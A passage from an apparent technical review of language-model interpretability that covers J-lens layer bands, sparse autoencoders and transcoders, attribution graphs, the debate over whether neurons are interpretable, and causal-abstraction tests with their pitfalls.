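Word length followed yet another pattern. A linear probe found almost no information about it at the word itself, but gained 38 points at the end of the question when the prompt included three worked examples.

A property as concrete as a letter can be easier to read in late layers than in early ones, if the model is prompted for it. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the late layers compute the letter, gather it from several tokens or only put it into a form that suits a linear probe. They did not intervene on the models, so the results don't show that the models use the signal.

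### The layer bands of the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides Claude's layers into three bands according to what the J-lens, which lists the words an activation tends to make the model say, can read there. Gurnee and colleagues first compared the J-lens vectors of different layers with CKA, using tokens in place of texts. The layers fell into an early block of about a third of the model, a long middle block and a short late one. Four further measures put the borders at about 38% and 92% of depth:

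| Measure | Early band | Middle band | Late band |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top J-lens words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Jumps |
| How far the scores single out a few words (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Whether the same word stays on top at nearby tokens (autocorrelation) | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Much larger | Rises again |

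One prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", "orange" topped the list over a range of layers, until "edly", the next token, replaced it in the last layers. When the prompt instead told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the list showed "arithmetic", "nine" and "seven" in successive layers, and then the next token. "Seven" is no more abstract than "nine", so depth within the middle band can follow the order of steps in a calculation.

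The agreement of the four measures is weaker evidence than it looks, since all four depend on the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test whose main measurement doesn't use it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries A and B,

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A,

and increased α from 0 to 1. At each layer they measured how far the activation h had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

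(h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖².

This is 0 for B and 1 for A. Over 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, the activation in early layers changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% depth onwards, it stayed near one end and switched abruptly to the other at some value of α. So something changes at about that depth, regardless of the lens's faults.

The test doesn't show that the early band is empty. A model can hold plenty of information before it resolves an ambiguity, and ordinary text never contains a mixture of two embeddings. For unmixed inputs, the name of the country appeared on the J-lens list after only a few layers. Busigin and Pinter found assembled words at layer 1 of Llama2-7B, and Acharya and colleagues found letters in embeddings, both at depths where the J-lens mostly shows noise in Claude. The lens's averaged shortcut is probably least accurate in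 the early band, where it skips the most layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the workspace may operate earlier, where the lens can't detect them. They add that the borders are more gradual in some models and look sharper when only some of the layers are sampled.

### Does the second half build anything new?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, conclude that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refines the choice of the next token. Apart from the last few, layers in that half changed the residual stream much less than layers in the first half did. Skipping one of them still affected the current prediction, but had little effect on the processing of later tokens. From about the middle onwards, the logit lens's predictions also moved steadily towards the model's final prediction.

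They also tested whether harder problems use deeper layers. If eₗ is the effect of skipping layer ℓ on later tokens, the depth score is

Σ ℓeₗ / Σ eₗ,

so a model that relied equally on layers 10 and 30 alone would score 20. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in a factual question. Finally, they fitted linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same percentage of depth matched best. The deeper model seems to spread similar processing over more layers, where a ladder of abstraction would have led one to expect new rungs at the top. Tenney and colleagues had seen a similar stretching between the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

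*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirmed that Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters under-use their depth across model sizes, training methods and tasks. But when Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers, so under-use isn't an unavoidable result of the design.

These findings are hard to reconcile with a workspace that lasts until 92% of Claude's depth. Part of the conflict may come from the measures. Csordás and colleagues tested effects on later tokens, and the attention heads that carry J-space content from token to token in Claude are concentrated in the first half of the middle band, roughly 38% to 65% of depth. After that point, a concept could still affect the current answer without being passed to later tokens. The order of "nine" and "seven" and the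 earlier effect of swapping an intermediate concept also suggest that Claude carries out successive steps at different depths. A depth score averaged over 20 examples per difficulty level could miss this. Alternatively, Llama and Claude may work differently.

### The shape of the relation

In models that predict the next token, the evidence suggests that representations depend less and less on wording over the early layers, and least somewhere in the middle. They then depend on it more as the model prepares to output a particular token. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a similar pattern in a study of multilingual models, where correlations between languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then declined.

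The depth at which the hump peaks varies. The decline starts at about half depth according to the logit lens in Llama, at three-quarters according to the correlations between languages, and at 92% according to the J-lens in Claude. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because the measures and models differ. Percentages of depth are still a better basis for comparing models than layer numbers, because layers at the same percentage matched well in the Qwen models.

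The hump also describes only what is most prominent at each depth. The residual stream can carry a word's spelling alongside its meaning, and a question can make the spelling prominent again near the final layer. Activations generally become more abstract with depth in the early part of a typical model, but depth alone is a poor guide to how abstract any single activation is. A researcher who finds a property with a probe at 60% depth still has to show that the probe works when the wording changes, for example by testing it on a vocabulary or language it wasn't trained on.

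## Neurons, features and circuits as units of description

To explain how a model gets from webs to eight legs, researchers have to divide the network into units and trace the connections between them. Neurons are the obvious choice because they are already part of the model's design. But many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so from 2023 many researchers trained a second network to find cleaner units. In October 2026, a researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

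### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. An early one, from 2023, turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language, DNA sequences and Hebrew text. For an activation h, an SAE computes

f = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c,

where E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each entry fᵢ is the strength of one latent, the SAE's own kind of neuron. The matching column of D, which has length 1, is the direction that the latent stands for. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

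‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises active latents, so most of them stay at 0 for any text. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some later versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest latents. After training, a person or a language model names each latent by reading the texts that activate it most.

This objective contains no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the description of an activation that scores best on it will use the same concepts as the model, and the names given to the features often look convincing. But the reconstruction is incomplete. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse the model performs when the later layers receive ĥ instead of h, using the best SAEs of the time. With an SAE at just one layer, the model usually predicted text no better than a model trained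 with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power.

### Splitting and absorption

The researcher chooses the number of latents, and this choice affects which concepts appear. A small SAE might have one latent for spiders, while a larger one might have separate latents for spiders in biology texts, in comics and in horror stories. This is called feature splitting. It is harmless if one only wants a finer description, but it means that the number of features counted in a model depends on the SAE as much as on the model.

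Absorption is more troublesome. Suppose a model represents "arachnid" by a direction a and "spider" by a direction s at right angles to it, both of length 1. A text about scorpions gives the activation a, and a text about spiders gives a + s. Two sets of latents can reconstruct both texts perfectly:

| Latents | Penalty for scorpions | Penalty for spiders |
|---|---|---|
| a and s | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
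| a and (a + s)/√2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Training favours the second set because its loss is lower. The "arachnid" latent then does not activate on spiders, because the "spider" latent already encodes that spiders are arachnids. Anyone who reads the texts that activate the "arachnid" latent will see scorpions, ticks and mites and label it "arachnid", but a detector built on it will miss spiders, the most common arachnids.

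*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether a large enough SAE finds a complete list of basic features. The first test moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace latents that behaved similarly, but others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller SAE had missed something. The second test trained another SAE on the columns of D, treating each latent's direction as an activation. Many latents were combinations of others, much as a latent for Madrid might combine "capital" and "Spain". These combinations often matched latents in a smaller SAE.

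Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, and the latents of large ones are often not basic. Another method might still find a unique set of units. Leask suggests either looking for such a method or choosing an SAE size that suits the task. The second option resembles Floridi's view of levels of abstraction, in which the purpose determines the observables.

### Tools that connect layers

An SAE describes one inspection point. Tracing how a latent at layer 10 affects one at layer 20 is difficult because the effect passes through thousands of neurons whose responses depend on everything else in the stream. Several related tools deal with this by changing what the small network reads and what it has to reproduce.

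| Tool | Reads | Has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The activation at one point | The same activation |
| Crosscoder | The residual stream at several layers | The stream at all of those layers |
| Transcoder | The input of one layer's MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The input of each layer's MLP | The output of every MLP, using latents from that layer and all earlier ones |

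A crosscoder is useful because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream normally stays there. Separate SAEs at 20 layers might each learn their own "spider" latent, while a crosscoder can use one latent with a different direction at each layer. The lengths of these directions show where the concept appears and where it fades.

Transcoders go further and imitate a computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, the latents fₖ at layer k read the stream there and can contribute to the MLP output at every layer from k onwards. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

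m̂ₗ = Σₖ Dₖ→ₗ fₖ, summed over all k ≤ ℓ,

plus an offset. Every latent reads from the stream with fixed weights and writes to it with fixed vectors, as a neuron does. If a latent of strength 4 writes the vector d, and a later latent reads with weights e, the first contributes 4(d · e) to the input of the second. With d · e = 0.5, that is 2.

### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph is a diagram of such contributions for one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic drew many of these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

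Lindsey and colleagues first had to make the imitation match the model exactly on this prompt. At each layer and token, they computed the transcoder's error, mₗ − m̂ₗ, and added it back as a fixed term. They also held each head's attention weights aⱼ and the model's rescaling factors constant at their values from the original run. The heads then only move and add vectors, so the input to each latent is an exact sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings, error terms and fixed offsets. The graph has an arrow for each contribution that remained after they removed the minor ones. They grouped latents with similar meanings by hand.

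In the finished graph, latents for Dallas and, to a lesser extent, latents for "state" activate a group for Texas. Latents for "capital" activate a second group, which promotes the names of capital cities in general. Together, the two groups raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through latents that promote "Austin" specifically. Another arrow runs from Dallas to the "Austin" latents, bypassing Texas. The model therefore uses both the two-step route and a direct association in parallel.

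The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its account on the original model. They replaced the activity of the Texas group with that of a California group, taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas group has the role shown in the graph. It is weaker evidence for the individual arrows, because the changed answer doesn't show which route the effect took.

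The method can fail, first, because of its error terms. If the Texas group received an input of 5, of which 2 came from error terms, 40% of that input would be unexplained. The method also freezes attention, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Dallas" rather than "capital". In a multiple-choice question, finding the right option may consist almost entirely of attending to the right place, and the graph would then show that the option's letter reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model selected it.

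Cross-layer transcoders can also take shortcuts, doing in one step what the model does in several, because a latent may write to all later layers. The group called "Texas" exists partly because a person repaired feature splitting by judging which latents belonged together. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are the successes.

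The same task can be traced without training a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE latents do. They traced the model's steps from a city to its state to the state's capital, and found that small sets of neurons encoded steps such as finding the city's state. If neurons describe the computation as well, there is less reason to accept the errors a transcoder introduces.

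### Are neurons "already clean"?

Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, goes much further. Cammarata recalls how hard neurons seemed to interpret in 2023. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many researchers blamed superposition, assuming that networks combine unrelated concepts to save space.

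Cammarata, who helped produce the early evidence for this view, now thinks the view was a misreading. Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the size and training data unchanged.

For language models, the essay gives rough estimates from Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. They count the two signs of a neuron separately, because the neurons in most current models can add their output vector or its opposite. Such a neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and its activation is

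SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If g · x is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and −5.7 when u · x is −2. If g · x is −3, the activations for the same two values of u · x are only −0.28 and 0.28. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that these four sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions, so a tool that covers only positive activations can miss much of what a neuron does.

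Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these half-neurons, or "poles", have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

The argument depends on what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who saw only the finished neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated. The idea is plausible, but it could excuse too much, since one can link almost any two concepts by a chain of small steps. Watching neurons during training is therefore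 a better test than inventing a chain afterwards, and Cammarata reports that the pattern held wherever this was possible.

### Goodfire's tests

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer's MLP in this model is split into many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

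In a test of sparsity, setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero caused a 2.9% rise in the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. So most of these activations matter little for ordinary prediction, at least within a single forward pass.

They then traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and sorted these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

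AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and Tigges and colleagues tested whether the descriptions could predict the neurons' behaviour. A model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back after an ablation undid 73% of the damage that could have been undone in this setup. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

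The simulation and the written texts are the most impressive results, because they require predictions about new cases. The 95% result is less impressive because random text is an easy comparison. A harder test would be whether a Colorado detector can distinguish Colorado from Utah. The results apply mainly to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, where Tigges and colleagues found neurons have most of their influence.

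Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on how much computing power it would take to reverse it. Bushnaq warned that small changes in loss can hide large drops in ability, particularly in good models. If doubling the computing power lowers a model's loss by 3%, for example, a 2.9% rise wastes nearly half of the computing power used in training. Nanda replied that he agreed with the general point but that the right conversion is hard to find.

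A repetition of the sparsity test on other models is more worrying for Goodfire. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary, dense models:

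| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even the model that Goodfire tested looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, though 12% would have been enough if all the neurons had been ranked together. inneratom-ai also found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. It is unknown whether this holds for the model Goodfire tested.

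### What the critics dispute

The harshest criticism concerns what the essay led people to believe. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. He is not hostile to the field, and in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he described a fast-growing number of successes. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thinks the essay misleads the public about the field's progress. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove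 AI* (2026), he objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Researchers could know what activates nearly every neuron and still not know how the neurons combine to produce an answer. In the Dallas example, the labels "Texas" and "capital" explain "Austin" only together with the arrows between them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, which form about 41 billion pairs. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

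Another objection concerns the texts used to test the descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to warn us about unexpected behaviour, so descriptions that work on familiar text prove little. testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests harder ones: patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The post also proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. I think this is the most useful of the objections because Goodfire could answer it with an experiment.

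Defenders of SAEs also need better controls. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Researchers should therefore find out how many units in an untrained model would get a sensible label before they count those that do in a trained model.

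### What both sides could accept

Part of the disagreement disappears if one looks at what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) does this by using the J-lens to read neurons' output vectors. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest that it mixes two unrelated subjects, but it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. A critic could accept these findings and still object that a list of such neurons isn't an explanation.

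Both sides could also accept that a neuron responding to several concepts is not proof of superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts by the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and there are no more concepts than neurons. This is one of three such cases in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. It supports Cammarata's argument against the old explanation, but it also shows that neurons can be the wrong units of description in a network without superposition.

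In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests a compromise in which the residual stream compresses concepts in this way but the neurons don't. The stream has more need for compression because, in Llama 3 70B for example, about 2.3 million neurons write to its 8,192 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If this is right, neurons would be good units for describing what the MLPs compute, but SAEs or crosscoders would still be needed to describe what the stream holds.

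In practice, the choice of unit can depend on how well each one works. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. As detectors of harmful text, neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who has no labels, or doesn't yet know what to look for, could therefore reasonably start with neurons, though a probe is probably still the better choice given a few thousand labelled examples of the one thing they want to catch.

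## Matching a simple algorithm to the network

Even an accurately labelled list of neurons or features doesn't show which steps turn a prompt into an answer. Researchers can also start with a simple algorithm, such as "identify the animal, then recall how many legs it has", and test whether the network follows it. If the network does, a relation called causal abstraction must hold between the algorithm and the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this relation exactly.

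### What has to match

The definition treats the algorithm and the network as the same kind of object, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An algorithm for (a + b) + c has three inputs, an intermediate sum s = a + b and an output y = s + c. The network's variables are the numbers in its activations. An alignment links the two in two steps:

1. Assign a group of network variables to each variable of the algorithm. The groups can't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them.
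2. For each group, choose a map that translates its values into values of the algorithm's variable. The map for s might translate one particular vector into "9".

Let τ stand for all these maps together, i for an intervention on the groups, and ω(i) for the matching intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every such i,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

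Altering the network, letting it finish and translating the result must give the same values as translating the alteration and running the algorithm with it. Here τ has the same role as g, the map from implementation states to algorithmic states in Marr's scheme. Agreement on ordinary inputs is not enough, because many algorithms give the same answers by different steps.

### One swap, worked through

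The usual test is an interchange intervention, which patches the network and compares its answer with the algorithm's prediction. If the base inputs are 1, 2, 3 and the source inputs are 4, 5, 6, the algorithm computes s = 4 + 5 = 9 on the source inputs. Moving this value into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. One then patches the group for s from the network's source run into its base run and checks whether the answer is 12. The answer would stay at 6 if the group had no influence, and would be 15 if it carried the sum of all three inputs.

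An answer of 12 is weak evidence that the group holds a + b, because the swap would also give 12 if the group held b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (10 + 2). With the source 4, 6, 9, the swap would instead give 13 for a + b, 16 for b + c and 15 for a + c. A good test therefore needs many pairs, including some on which rival algorithms give different answers.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If 930 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted answer, the accuracy is 93%. A perfect abstraction would score 100%, but work on large models usually aims for an approximate one, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes. Guessing gets about half of the swaps right when the answers are evenly split between yes and no, so the score should be compared with a baseline.

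### Searching for the map

The hard part is finding the groups, because single neurons may be the wrong units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

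The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose we align h₁ with x₁ and move its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm now has two true inputs and outputs "true". But in the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is "false". If we first rotate the pair back by 20°, the two coordinates are x₁ and x₂ and every swap gives the same output in both, so the network matches the algorithm in these coordinates but not neuron by neuron.

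Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. One chooses a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates that should stand for the variable, and starts with an arbitrary rotation matrix R. For each pair of inputs, the altered activation is

h′ = R⁻¹(m ⊙ Rh_source + (1 − m) ⊙ Rh_base),

where m is 1 for the chosen coordinates and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Training adjusts R, but not the network, until the outputs agree with the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The accuracy on pairs held back from training is the result. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to use. As *PLOT* (2026) points out, locating a variable can still require a separate search at many layers and positions.

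Geiger and colleagues applied the search to a network trained on hierarchical equality. In this task, the network receives two pairs of objects and should answer "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm, which checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results, matched the network with 100% accuracy.

In a second test, which also reached 100%, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. The algorithm's variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues could split the matching part of the activation into one piece for each word, so it held the two words rather than the relation between them. The description "the model represents entailment here" was therefore wrong despite the perfect score, and only a test with a more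 detailed algorithm revealed the error.

### Matching networks that can't do the task

A rotation is a modest kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
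- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough variables, in a suitable order, for those of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because an activation that identifies its input contains everything needed to compute the algorithm's variables. An unrestricted map can therefore compute those variables itself and, after a swap, return whichever activation leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. In the addition example, it would return some activation that makes the network output 12, even if the network never adds a and b.

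The proof only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. For the hierarchical equality task, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps (rotations or reflections), accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell sharply at the third layer, which would suggest that the two verdicts are no longer separately available there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

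They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task from Makelov and colleagues' study of GPT-2 Small, in which the model must name the person who is given something. The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks the recipient. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. These untrained models don't meet the proof's last condition, so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

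On the equality task, the match between the network and an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps. Still, a high score from a powerful map can't show on its own that a network has learned an algorithm.

### 85 circuits for one logic gate

Even with much simpler maps, more than one algorithm may match the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively for explanations.

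They searched in two ways. They started from the network and listed every circuit that still computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed, then every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started from the algorithm, taking two ways of building XOR and looking for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention.

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
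| Readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Readings in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect alignments for the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect alignments. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, but didn't remove the problem. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

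Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second case may be harmless, because a network can hold spare copies of a variable. If a circuit computes XOR after the rest of the network is removed, that shows what the circuit can do alone, which may differ from what it does in the whole network. The perfect alignments for two different algorithms are harder to explain away.

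Researchers have since found the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concludes that the different circuits perform the same function and are interchangeable. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If this holds more widely, the answers that most need checking are also the most likely to have several explanations.

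### Restricting the map

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. Their own data give this some support. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to 100% accuracy only at the end. The most complex non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate throughout training.

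However, a restriction to linear maps can miss a real variable. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol as a direction and its position in a sequence as the length of the vector along that direction. No rotation puts the symbol and its position into separate coordinates. As of 2025, they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

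Linear maps can also find variables that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent speaker of English follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They searched for this rule in Pythia 1B, using a rotation followed by a linear mixing of two coordinates. Swapping the supposed variable they found strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs on sentences held back from training.

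A made-up activation with two numbers, g and n, shows how this can happen. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let the verb be "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). We can also describe the activation by g and n − 2g, which is a reversible linear map. For "man", n − 2g is 1. If we keep that value and replace g with the woman's 1, n becomes 3 and the verb changes to "are". The swap links a direction that distinguishes the subjects to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. The misleading patches that Makelov and colleagues found work in a similar way, but here the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb.

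The study's second case is more troubling because, unlike the rule about gender, it concerns a plausible algorithm, in this case for adding two-digit numbers. For 27 + 64, the algorithm adds the units, carries the 1, and gets 91. Replacing that carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer to 81. Pure rotations had failed to find this carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found it. Yet when Sutter and colleagues removed both of the map's dimensions from the residual stream, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. Later layers might have compensated for the loss, but the result is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on this "carry".

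Allowing only rotations would have avoided the false carry, but Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also create false features, under stricter conditions. Restricting the map rules out the most far-fetched matches, but one still has to test whether the model uses the features that remain.

### Requiring the match to hold for new inputs

A map that itself computes the algorithm for one set of inputs may fail on others. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the task about who receives what in the 2025 study, using entirely different names in the training and test sentences, the learned non-linear map scored poorly. Their main results also came from held-out sentences, but the map could have seen the names in training. A map's score can therefore depend heavily on what counts as a new input.

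Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense. They compare this to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on loose definitions of computation, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They distinguish a good explanation from a match mainly by generalization, meaning that a good explanation predicts what a system will do in cases nobody has examined. For example, if a child who compares shapes and faces really uses the algorithm for hierarchical equality, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. They cite a similar result for language models, where variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would solve a new version of a task correctly.

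This is the best of the replies for most purposes, but it doesn't resolve the XOR case or the false carry. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, and the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted are right on all of them, so there is no new input on which they could fail. The carry algorithm gives the right answer to every two-digit sum, so ordinary sums can't expose it either, and the map itself worked on held-out sums. The ablation exposed it because it was a kind of intervention the map hadn't been trained to pass. Testing an explanation on new cases therefore has to include new interventions as well as new texts.

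### Accepting several explanations

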